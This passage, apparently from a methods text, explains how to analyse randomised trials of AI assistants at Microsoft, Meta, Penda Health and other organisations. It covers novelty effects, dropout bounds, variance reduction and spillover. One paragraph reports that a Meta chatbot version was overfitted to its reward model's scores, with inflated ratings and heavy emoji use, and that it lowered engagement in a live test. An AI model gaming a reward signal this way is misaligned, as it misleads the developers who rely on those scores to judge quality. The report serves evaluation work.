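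In phase 2, the new model alone increased dismissals, while the new model with four changes to the editor reduced them by 10.1% compared with the control. One of these changes was the setting described earlier that stops ignored suggestions from reappearing. The group with the full package had 22.4% fewer dismissals than a group in the same trial that had everything except this setting. The group without the setting must therefore have had about 16% more dismissals than the control (0.899 / 0.776 = 1.16), so the reduction came from the setting and not from the new model.

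Even that improvement may be partly luck. Its p-value was 0.045, and the trial reported 12 metrics. With 12 independent metrics and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. A *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0042. The faster responses pass this threshold, but the fall in dismissals does not. The correction also does not account for the 24 candidate models Microsoft tried across the two phases. Microsoft chose the winners using the same trials that supply the published results, and models chosen this way have usually benefited from some luck. A fresh trial of the chosen model would give a fairer estimate.

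Besides the phases' different baselines, dates and users, there is another reason not to combine their results. Microsoft's counts of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model writes, leave out the separate model for code at the cursor. In phase 2, the count therefore compares a model that does all three jobs with one that does two. Tokens per response fell by 58.9% in phase 1 and rose by 21.0% in phase 2, but multiplying these changes (0.411 × 1.21 = 0.50) does not show that the final model writes half as much as the original system. To measure the total change, Microsoft would have to test the final system against the original one, which it has not done.

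### Seven-day tests of Meta's AI characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, including eight that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. In each test, Meta randomly assigned users to the new model or the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared the two groups over seven days.

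The tests had two main outcomes. *Engagement breadth* is the share of time periods in which a user engages with the characters, averaged over everyone in the group. *Engagement depth* is

depth = (total engagement in the group) / (number of users with any engagement).

The paper doesn't say which activity counts as engagement, so readers can't tell whether a deeper user sends more messages or spends more time.

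Seven of the eight models raised both breadth and depth. The 11th version increased breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and the 14th increased them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Some of the gains came from new features. When Meta let characters draw pictures on request, breadth rose by 1.7% compared with a text-only version.

The exception was the 12th version, which left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9%. Meta trains these models with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored the 12th version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. On conversations from internal testing, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had fitted the 12th version too closely to the reward model's scores on user conversations.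 The 12th version also used far more emojis. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning sign. The live test was essential here because the scores on user conversations alone suggested a large improvement.

Engagement depth can mislead because it leaves out users who never engage, and the model can affect who engages. Suppose each group has 100 users. With the old model, 20 users send ten messages each, so depth is 200/20, or 10. With the new model, 20 users still send ten messages each, and ten who would not have engaged with the old model send two each. The total rises to 220, but depth falls to 220/30, or 7.3. Conversely, a model that drove casual users away would raise depth while reducing the total. Dividing the total by all 100 users avoids this problem.

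### Novelty effects

People often use something more just because it is new. This *novelty effect* can make a short trial overestimate the lasting effect. If a new model permanently raises use by 2%, and curiosity adds another 8% in the first week and half as much each week after that, a one-week trial would measure a 10% increase.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in use | 10% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% |

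A seven-day trial would measure an increase of 10%, five times the lasting effect. A short trial can also underestimate the lasting effect if people need time to get used to a change before they benefit from it.

Meta's seven-day test period includes each day of the week once, which balances weekday and weekend use. But it is too short to show whether people still enjoy a character's pictures a month later, and the main text of Nie and colleagues' paper doesn't report a test of whether the gains lasted. This matters more when a company repeats the procedure, because if every new version gets a 5% boost that fades before the next release, each will beat its predecessor without any lasting increase in use. Nie and colleagues show that engagement grew over the nine months after launch, but they caution that the new models don't explain all of this growth.

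Meta could measure the combined effect by keeping a small random group on the launch model through several releases. Those users would miss improvements for months, but comparing them with everyone else would show how much of the gain had lasted.

### MATRI: the same 14 days for every user

*MATRI* describes a WhatsApp assistant that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies for users in India. The assistant looks up passages in medical guidelines and uses a language model to write the reply. The trial compared it with the platform's existing system, which recognises a user's intent and answers accordingly. The main analysis covers the period from 27 February 2026, after the changes to the assignment code mentioned earlier. From then on, the platform assigned each new user to one of the two systems with equal probability after sign-up.

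New users kept joining throughout the trial, so by the end some had been able to write for months and others for only a few days. To give everyone the same amount of time, the main analysis uses a *fixed follow-up window*. It counts each person's messages in the 14 days after their assignment and leaves out people who joined too late to complete the 14 days. This exclusion does not bias the comparison because it depends on the joining date and not on anything the assistant did. Without a fixed window, MATRI users had an average of 84.0 days of follow-up and the others 82.9, which alone would have given MATRI slightly more messages.

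Users assigned to MATRI averaged 1.137 messages and those assigned to the older system averaged 0.725, counting the majority who never wrote anything substantive as zero. The difference is 0.412 messages, with a 95% interval from 0.342 to 0.484, calculated by resampling whole users. MATRI users sent 1.57 times as many messages on average.

Nearly all of this difference comes from people who would probably have written anyway. MATRI raised the share of users who wrote at all by a factor of only 1.06, but those who wrote sent 1.48 times as many messages, for a combined factor of 1.57. The share who sent more than five messages rose from 3.6% to 6.4%. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other windows.

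| Time since assignment | Wrote at least once, MATRI | Wrote at least once, older system | Messages per user, MATRI | Messages per user, older system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 18.6% | 17.4% | 0.870 | 0.553 | 1.57 |
| 14 days | 21.4% | 20.2% | 1.137 | 0.725 | 1.57 |
| 30 days | 25.4% | 25.2% | 1.722 | 1.067 | 1.61 |

After 30 days, the longest window, the gap between the groups in the share of people who had written something had nearly closed, so MATRI may have prompted some people to write sooner without increasing how many eventually did. The difference in total messages shows no sign of a novelty effect. Subtracting the 14-day averages from the 30-day averages suggests that MATRI users sent about 1.7 times as many messages as the comparison group in the second half of the month. The ratio is approximate because the 30-day figures leave out several thousand people who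 joined late.

More messages could mean that MATRI's answers were more useful or that they left more questions unanswered. The two groups' messages were fairly similar. A language model that wasn't shown which system each person had used classified 66.3% of MATRI users' messages and 64.2% of other users' messages as relevant to maternal health.

### When the new version changes the number of sessions

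MATRI's researchers counted messages, but when people use an assistant in separate sessions, the number of sessions can also be an outcome. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two personas for the chatbot on Agnes AI, a platform that also makes images, videos, slides and reports. Over 18 days, 4,865 new users got a warm, empathetic and more engaging persona and 4,721 got a concise, neutral one. Both personas ran on the same model. One author works at the company behind the platform.

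Users of the warm persona had 8.1% more sessions and 24.2% more *chat rounds* (a user's message and the replies to it), and they created 12.3% more files. If these percentages compare simple averages per user, they created more files per session but fewer per chat round.

| Files created | Calculation | Effect of the warm persona |
|---|---|---|
| Per user | 1.123 | +12% |
| Per session | 1.123 / 1.081 | +4% |
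| Per chat round | 1.123 / 1.242 | −10% |

Only the figure per user compares two groups that random assignment made alike. The warm persona caused some sessions that would not otherwise have happened, so the sessions in the two groups differ in kind as well as in persona. The other figures are still useful for some purposes. For example, a company that pays for computing by the reply might care that each file now takes more conversation.

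This can even make a better model look worse. Suppose each person brings ten tasks to model A, one per session, and solves six. With model B, people solve an average of 6.5 of the same ten, and they like it enough to try three harder tasks as well, of which they solve an average of 0.9.

| | Sessions per user | Solved per user | Success per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 6.0 | 60% |
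| Model B, the same ten tasks | 10 | 6.5 | 65% |
| Model B, the extra tasks | 3 | 0.9 | 30% |
| Model B, all tasks | 13 | 7.4 | 57% |

The company sees only the first and last rows, because its log doesn't identify the extra sessions. Success per session falls by three points even though B is better at the original tasks and solves more problems per user, and assigning more users wouldn't help.

The company also cannot assume that extra sessions are good news, because people sometimes open a new chat after a bad answer. The number of problems solved per assigned user is easier to interpret because failed attempts don't increase it, although easy and hard problems count equally.

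The first session is cleaner for comparing single sessions, because every user has one and starts it before the chatbot has replied. Li and colleagues grouped users by their opening message. Among people who came to socialise, the warm persona increased chat rounds in the first session by 16.0% but had no significant effect on files. It increased chat rounds by 15.9% and files by 18.7% among people who came to explore a topic, and had no significant effects among people who came to complete a task.

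Data from the first session alone can't show how a persona affects return visits. The warm persona increased the number of later sessions by 12.2% among users who had started with a task and by 49.4% among those who had come to socialise. Its effect on the number of sessions also grew during the trial, whereas a novelty effect would have shrunk. Li and colleagues would have underestimated the effect if they had stopped early.

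These counts depend on how Li and colleagues defined a session. They split each Agnes user's single continuous chat wherever at least 30 minutes passed between rounds. If the warm persona leads someone to send a message partway through what would have been a 40-minute break, two sessions can become one. Counting each person's days of use or total chat rounds would avoid this problem.

### Users who leave during the trial

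A related problem arises when one version makes more people stop using the assistant. If model B frustrates beginners and most of them leave in the first week, its remaining users will be mostly experts. B's success rate may then rise above A's in the second week, even though B itself has not improved.

Users who leave send no more messages, so average usage should count them as zero from then on, as in MATRI. Their success rate after leaving is undefined because they have no sessions that could succeed or fail. Counting them as failures would be a judgement about what leaving means.

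An analyst can instead work out how much the users who left could affect the comparison. Suppose that after two weeks, 800 of the 1,000 users assigned to A are still active, and 480 of them (60%) solved their latest problem. For B, 900 are still active and 585 (65%) solved theirs. If B keeps everyone A would have kept, 100 of B's active users would have left under A, but the data don't show which ones.

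- If all 100 solved their latest problem, removing them leaves 485 successes among 800 users, or 60.6%.
- If none of them did, removing them leaves 585 successes among 800 users, or 73.1%.

B's advantage among people who would have stayed with either model is therefore between 0.6 and 13.1 points, before allowing for sampling error. Statisticians call these limits *trimming bounds*. Both favour B here, but with more unequal dropout they would often have opposite signs. The difference in dropout is also a result, and the most reliable one in this example, because the company knows whether each assigned user was still active.

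### Sales assistants on 100 websites

Tannenbaum planned to use trimming bounds for part of the trial of sales assistants, because the people who start a chat with a machine might differ from those who start one with a human. The trial ran on 60 online shops and 40 travel and service sites from 1 May to 30 September 2026, with 14.8 million visitors. Many of the sites joined through Tannenbaum's network of clients and agencies. Javo, the assistant that Tannenbaum's company sells, is the openly available model Qwen3-32B, trained further on 4.6 million conversations between buyers and sellers.

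On 80 of the sites, a single random draw assigned 20% of visitors to no assistant, 40% to Javo and 40% to an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On the other 20 sites, which had staff who answered chats, 10% of visitors got no assistant, and 30% each got Javo, the GPT-5.2 assistant and the human staff. Visitors kept the same condition for the whole trial.

| Javo compared with | Outcome | Relative difference (95% interval) |
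|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% (5.1 to 14.9) |
| GPT-5.2 | Share of chatting visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead | +21.6% (16.9 to 26.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% (11.2 to 22.6) |
| Human staff | Share of chatting visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead | +0.5% (−5.0 to 6.0) |

Randomising visitors once for several comparisons requires fewer visitors, because those assigned to Javo can count in every comparison. But the results are then not independent. If the Javo group happens to include a few unusually big spenders, Javo looks better against every alternative. Three favourable results from this trial are therefore weaker evidence than three from separate trials.

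#### Comparing two models inside the same product

Tannenbaum gave Javo and GPT-5.2 the same *scaffold*, meaning everything around the model: the chat window, the greeting, the catalogue search tools, and the filters that check prices and discounts. A sales trainer also spent 14 hours writing extra instructions for GPT-5.2 on how to sell, as long as Tannenbaum's team had spent on Javo's instructions. The trial thus compares two assistants that each had some preparation, not just two models. Tannenbaum notes that a newer general-purpose model could close the gap.

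The comparison with GPT-5.2 includes only visitors who sent a message. This kind of filter can bias a randomised comparison, but it is reasonable here because visitors wrote their first message before either model had produced any text. The share of visitors who sent a message was also almost identical, at 8.07% for Javo and 8.06% for GPT-5.2.

The argument doesn't apply to the human staff, who had a different greeting. Only 5.8% of visitors in the staff group started a chat, though this figure includes hours when no staff were available. Under the plan, Javo could do up to 10% worse than the staff and still count as "non-inferior", but the results section uses a limit of 7%. The interval satisfies both limits, but Tannenbaum doesn't report registering the study, so readers can't check when the limit changed.

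#### Two results that are hard to reconcile

The 16.9% difference in revenue also needs an explanation. The choice of model can't affect visitors who never chat, because they see the same button and greeting either way, so the whole difference must come from the 8% who chatted. If the only difference was that 21.6% more of them bought something, chatting visitors would have to account for 78% of all revenue. Tannenbaum's planning assumptions were that 8% of visitors would chat, 8% of those would buy, and 2.2% of all visitors would buy, which puts chatting visitors' share of purchases at about 29%. With that share, their average order would also have to be about 30% larger with Javo.

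The results also imply that GPT-5.2 reduced revenue by about 6% compared with no assistant, because revenue was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no assistant and 16.9% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2 (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94). Chance could explain part of this difference, and the two comparisons may weight the sites differently. The plan didn't include a direct comparison between GPT-5.2 and no assistant, although the trial collected the data for one. Outside researchers would need to check the data before anyone relies on the size of these effects.

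#### Looking for a novelty effect by week

Tannenbaum estimated Javo's effect on revenue separately for each week of the trial, to see whether it faded. This check can easily miss a novelty effect on a website where most visitors are new each week. If shoppers enjoy the assistant on their first visit and ignore it afterwards, the weekly average stays level because every week brings a similar share of first-time visitors. It would be better to group results by the time since each person's first visit, much as the MATRI researchers measured time from each user's assignment.

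### Using data from before the trial

During the two-month A/A test, the sites also recorded each visitor's visits and spending, and Tannenbaum used these records to make the later comparisons more precise. Some people always spend more than others, which adds noise to the difference between groups. The company can remove part of this noise if it already knows who those people are.

Write Y<sub>i</sub> for the outcome of user *i* during the trial, X<sub>i</sub> for a measurement of the same user from before it, and X̄ for the average of X. The adjusted outcome is

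Y<sub>i</sub> − θ(X<sub>i</sub> − X̄), with θ = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X).

The analyst then compares the groups' averages of the adjusted outcome. This doesn't change what the trial estimates, because random assignment gives both groups the same expected X. It only corrects for chance differences between them. With this choice of θ, the variance of the adjusted outcome is

Var(Y) − Cov(X, Y)² / Var(X) = (1 − r²) Var(Y),

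where *r* is the correlation between X and Y. Online experimenters call this method *CUPED*.

In the invented company with 2,000 users, each person held ten sessions and a fifth of the variance lay between users, which gave a standard error of 1.16 points. Suppose the company also has ten sessions per user from the month before, and that people's underlying success rates haven't changed. The correlation between a user's two monthly success rates is then

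r = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 10 × 0.2 / 2.8 = 0.71.

The standard error falls to 1.16 × √(1 − 0.71²), or about 0.81 points. Without the old data, the company would need roughly twice as many users for the same precision. In this example θ also equals 0.71, so if B's users happened to solve one percentage point more of their problems than A's users before the trial, the adjustment subtracts 0.71 points from B's lead.

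X must be measured before assignment. If B works partly by encouraging people to return, adjusting for the number of sessions during the trial would remove some of B's effect.

New users have no earlier data, so Tannenbaum gives them the site's average. This makes X<sub>i</sub> − X̄ zero and leaves their outcomes unchanged. Including them does no harm, but the adjustment doesn't reduce the variation among their outcomes. If half of the company's 2,000 users were new and otherwise similar to the rest, the standard error would fall only from 1.16 to 1.00.

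Everyone in the persona trial was new, and the MATRI trial assigned people as they joined, so neither trial could adjust for earlier use of the product. Researchers can still adjust for what they know about a new user before the assistant first replies, such as the language or topic of the opening message, though these details probably predict later use less well than past use would. The Copilot trials sampled from existing users of the editor. Many of them must have dismissed suggestions before, and adjusting for this might have narrowed the wide interval for dismissals, but Microsoft doesn't mention such an adjustment in its account of the analysis.

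## Trials that randomised clinicians and looked for spillover

A doctor who gets an AI assistant's advice on one patient may remember it when treating the next. If a trial randomises individual patients, the doctor may apply what they learned to patients in the comparison group. Similarly, if a company randomises individual sessions, users may carry what they learned into comparison sessions.

Researchers can keep a clinician from treating patients in both arms by assigning clinicians instead of patients, but a trial with 10,000 patients may then have only 100 random assignments. Clinicians can also still learn from colleagues in the other arm.

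### Two studies at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice. Both studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model.

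*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a rollout from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, so 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

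A panel of 108 physicians judged a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes alone, without knowing who had the tool. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 6.9 to 24.2) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3).

Those intervals treat visits as independent. The physicians rated about 53 visits per clinician over the study, so an intraclass correlation of just 0.02 would double the variance. Korom and colleagues therefore also fitted a model that allows for correlation within each clinician and adjusts for the clinic and some patient characteristics. This model gave reductions of 16.8% and 12.2%, both still statistically significant.

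The 12.7% reduction in treatment errors is the combined effect of the software and a coaching campaign. In the first month, before the coaching began, errors fell by only 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1). Penda then appointed "peer champions" and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began in 16 Penda clinics four days after the rollout ended. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to a group with the tool and 51 to a group without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Family physicians who didn't know which group the officer was in then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms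 or needed emergency care.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The main analysis used a mixed-effects model with a separate level for each officer and each clinic. The estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08).

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of assignment | Clinician, within each clinic | Clinical officer |
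| Outcome | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Allowance for clustering | By clinician, in a secondary analysis | By officer and clinic, in the main analysis |
| Result | 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (6.9 to 24.2) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3) | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

In the later trial, the adjusted result favours the tool, but the raw percentages slightly favour doing without it. This is probably because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 8.6% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%, respectively.

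This can reverse a comparison. Suppose the tool prevents a quarter of failures in each of two clinics, cutting the rate from 4% to 3% in one with very sick patients and from 1% to 0.75% in the other. If three quarters of the patients with the tool come from the first clinic, and three quarters of those without it come from the second, the overall failure rates are 2.4% with the tool and 1.75% without, so the tool looks harmful.

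Adjusting for the clinic is therefore sensible, but some clinics had few patients in one group to compare with the other. Kawangware had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without. Randomising officers separately within each clinic, as Penda did in the rollout, would have made the result less dependent on the statistical model.

### Better notes and similar recoveries

The two studies' results were consistent where they measured similar things. Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 2,000 sets of notes. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (1.28 to 2.36), and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). Korom and colleagues found no clear difference in recovery. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, but only about 39%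 of patients answered.

Errors in the notes are far more common than failed treatments. The published figures for the rollout imply that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, and that the tool prevented about seven such errors per 100 visits. Most primary care patients get better anyway. If one prevented error in 50 would have led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. The later trial could not have detected an effect this small, since its interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

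Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and assumed a design effect of 1.5 and a 10% loss of patients. For failure rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)² × 1.5,

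where 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a 5% threshold. Doubling this and allowing for lost patients gives the following totals, starting from a failure rate of 2%.

| Failure rate with the tool | Reduction | Patients to enrol | Officers, at 90 patients each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 50% | 7,700 | 86 |
| 1.5% | 25% | 36,000 | 400 |
| 1.8% | 10% | 244,000 | 2,700 |

Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would require more officers, not just a longer trial. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.0056. Even with unlimited patients, 50 officers per group would therefore provide only as much information as about 8,900 independent patients, fewer than the roughly 10,800 needed.

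Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in one group and 17 in the other. Simulations for the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. The trial therefore can't show that the tool is as safe as ordinary care, although reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

### Learning and leakage between colleagues

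During the rollout, AI Consult also ran invisibly for clinicians who didn't have it, so Korom and colleagues could count the alerts those clinicians would have received. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others.

This suggests that clinicians learned to avoid problems before the tool flagged them, or at least learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. If Penda had switched the tool on or off visit by visit, clinicians would have carried these habits into the visits without it, which is good evidence for randomising clinicians rather than visits.

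The steady rate among the other clinicians suggests that these habits didn't spread much. But their notes got longer, from about 400 to 490 characters, and one clinician with the tool described "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Penda had no comparison clinics where nobody used the tool, so the data can't show whether the notes grew because of spillover or a general change.

Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that officers in shared clinics may have exchanged ideas, and a faulty setting briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. The earlier rollout may also have caused contamination. Unless the trial kept the old groups, many control officers had probably used AI Consult until a few days before it began. Random assignment would balance that experience between the groups, but anything officers had learned from the tool and retained would still shrink the difference between them.

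### A Nigerian trial with two kinds of reviewer

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* that a reviewer judging care from notes can check whether the notes make sense, but not whether the clinician missed or left out something important. In their own trial, at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, a physician therefore also examined every patient.

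Each of 21 community health workers saw a patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without being told which was which. The researchers randomised only the order in which the physician read the plans, which mattered because physicians tended to judge the first plan more harshly. The analysis of physicians' judgements leaves out the early visits because a software fault had always shown the original plan first.

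The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback improved care for 95%. However, the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of about 4.0 points to an increase of 2.2. Laboratory tests also provided little evidence of better care, as the revised plans included 27 more anaemia tests, of which one was positive.

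Academic physicians then reviewed the notes of 59 patients, chosen because the on-site physicians had judged the original plan very harmful or the two plans very different. By the academics' count, the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. By the on-site physicians' judgements, the reduction for the same patients was 3.6 points, which could easily be chance. The academics may have recognised long-term risks, especially from high blood pressure, that the on-site physicians underrated, or the on-site physicians may have known things about the patients that weren't in the notes. With only 59 patients, chance could also explain much of the gap between the reviewers.

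This result is a reason for caution about the error counts from Penda, which also came from notes. But Abaluck and colleagues tested a different tool with less trained staff, and their design has limits. The revised plan always came second, so the comparison includes any improvements the health workers would have made just by looking at their plan again. Each health worker also saw 25 to 40 patients, and if they learned from the feedback, their later "unassisted" plans improved too. The comparison leaves out that benefit.

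The analysis clusters by patient, which is enough for a claim about these 21 health workers. A claim about other health workers would require clustering by health worker, with the corrections for few clusters described earlier. The patients' recovery can't help settle the question, because the physicians treated every patient and the health workers' plans had no effect on care.

### A hospital trial with a third group

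In *two-stage randomisation*, researchers first randomly choose which groups of people will have any access to the treatment, then randomly choose who gets it within those groups. They can then measure spillover by comparing untreated people in the chosen groups with people in groups where nobody was treated, as *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) explains.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used this design at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. The assistant was a chatbot for patients, who received a link after booking an appointment online. The researchers first randomly assigned 179 physicians, 117 to an "exposed" group and 62 to an unexposed group. They then randomly offered the chatbot for half of the online appointments with exposed physicians. They didn't tell the physicians about the experiment.

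| Group | Offered the chatbot | Physician also sees patients who were offered it | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Yes | Yes | 5,828 |
| Control | No | Yes | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | No | No | 6,010 |

Comparing the treatment and control groups gives the direct effect of offering the chatbot, with the same physicians in both groups. The difference between the control and unexposed groups gives the spillover, since neither group had the chatbot and only the physicians' experience with it differed. These two effects add up to the difference between the treatment and unexposed groups.

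The chatbot was much more cautious about medicines than about tests. It added a warning 87.6% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without any warning 94.5% of the time when it mentioned them. In line with this, the offer reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from almost 89%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 22%. Total spending hardly changed. The trial doesn't show whether patients were better off, because some of the missing prescriptions may have been useful.

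Chen and colleagues don't cluster the standard errors for these direct effects, because they randomised each appointment separately. Clustering by physician makes little difference, raising the standard error for prescriptions from 0.6 to 0.7 points and leaving the one for tests at 0.8.

Patients could carry effects from one visit to the next, since someone with two appointments might get the link for only one of them. When only each patient's first visit during the experiment was counted, the effects were −3.7 points for prescriptions and +3.6 for tests, so the main finding doesn't depend on repeat visits.

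### The effect among actual users

Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they were offered it, or 17.1%. The 4.6-point fall is an intention-to-treat effect, averaged over everyone who got the offer. It can be divided into two parts:

−4.6 = 0.171 × (effect on users) + 0.829 × (effect on non-users).

If the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, the second part is zero and the effect on users is −4.6 / 0.171, or about −27 points. After adjusting for patient characteristics and physicians, Chen and colleagues get −26.7, which implies an interval of about −34 to −19. For diagnostic tests, the same calculation turns +2.7 into +16.1 points. Dividing by take-up also multiplies the standard error by almost six, so the larger estimate is not stronger evidence.

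Besides random assignment, this calculation rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody in the control group used the chatbot. This is plausible, because each link was personal and expired after the visit.
- The offer changed nothing for patients who didn't use the chatbot.
- One patient's access didn't affect another patient's care. *Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Network Interference and Noncompliance* (2020) points out that other people's access could affect both whether someone uses a treatment and what happens to them afterwards.

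The second assumption is the least certain. The hospital also sent patients a message encouraging them to use the tool, which may have led some to consult a different chatbot that the researchers couldn't observe. If prescriptions fell by one point among recorded non-users, the effect on users would be −22 points instead of −27.

The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. The researchers could analyse 1,192 exchanges from 956 visits, so most users sent only one message. It would be surprising if a single reply so often led to a visit without any prescription.

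Even if −27 is right, it applies to the people who chose to use the chatbot. They were younger than the other patients and more likely to be male, employed and on their first visit. The −4.6 figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to send everyone the same link. Neither number would be reliable for a hospital that made the chatbot compulsory.

### How much the null spillover result shows

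Chen and colleagues found no significant differences between the control and unexposed groups. For example, about 21–22% of visits in each group included a diagnostic test. The exposed physicians' habits showed no lasting change after the experiment, so there was no sign of a skilling effect. The researchers conclude that the chatbot's effects came from patients' own use and did not spread through physicians.

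This is weak evidence because the physicians had so little exposure. They were assigned to see many patients with access, but *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* (2018) defines spillover by how many of a person's peers actually took the treatment. Patients who used their access made up 8.6% of the exposed physicians' online appointments. Each physician saw eight or nine of these patients in a month, along with many walk-in patients.

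Suppose a physician's willingness to prescribe falls in proportion to the share of patients who use the chatbot, and would fall by 10 points if everyone used it. If 8.6% of patients used it, willingness would fall by about 0.9 points, which this trial would probably not detect.

The spillover comparison is also less precise than the direct one, because it compares different physicians. If differences between physicians accounted for a tenth of the variance in testing, a simple comparison of the control and unexposed groups would have a standard error of about 2.2 points and could miss a spillover as large as the direct effect of 2.7 points. Chen and colleagues improve on this by comparing each physician with the same physician's earlier weeks, which removes stable differences between physicians, but the comparison still relies on only 62 unexposed physicians.

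Exposed physicians may also have influenced their unexposed colleagues, which would hide spillover by making the two groups more alike. Chen and colleagues consider this unlikely because physicians worked in separate rooms and the unexposed group's prescribing remained stable.

The researchers limit the null result to the exposure rate in their experiment. The result is also a poor guide to what would happen at Penda, where clinicians repeatedly read the assistant's advice themselves, whereas the Sichuan physicians encountered such advice only through what a few patients told them.

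### Colleagues who share an assistant's output

Office workers can affect each other much more directly than these physicians did, as in the earlier example of a report template that reaches a colleague assigned to the other model.

A company can measure this by randomising workspaces first and users second. Suppose it gives model B to no users in 30 workspaces, a random half of users in another 30, and all users in a further 30. The table shows invented success rates.

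| Who has model B | Users on model A | Users on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | – |
| Half of the users | 63% | 66% |
| Everybody | – | 68% |

A trial that randomised users within ordinary workspaces would measure only the middle row and estimate a gain of 3 points. The other rows show that users on A also gain 3 points from their colleagues' access to B, and that the global effect is 8 points. The hospital trial had no equivalent of the last row, so it couldn't measure the effect of giving every patient access.

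Measuring spillover this way takes many workspaces. If average success rates vary between workspaces with a standard deviation of 5 points, comparing 30 workspaces with another 30 gives a standard error of at least 1.3 points, no matter how many sessions each workspace has. The 3-point spillover would be just detectable. Adjusting for each workspace's success rate before the trial would reduce the standard error.

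The company also has to choose how many workspaces to put in each row. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) provides a general method for planning such trials and suggests extending them over several periods to see how spillover changes. Extending the trial would suit shared work, because a template written in the first week may not reach most of the team until the second month.

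## Experiments and incident reports on whether ratings and usage track quality

A company can correctly randomise, allow for spillover and calculate standard errors, and still launch the worse version because it measured the wrong outcome. Most trials of assistants rely on ratings or usage, which are easy to collect. Evidence on whether these track quality comes from companies that misread their own tests and from experiments that measured quality separately.

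### More queries and revenue from worse search results

A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once gave some users very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Users searched again because their first search had failed, and clicked more ads because the ads looked relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers leave.

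Bing's managers wanted a larger share of all searches, so they cared about the total number of queries per month:

queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session).

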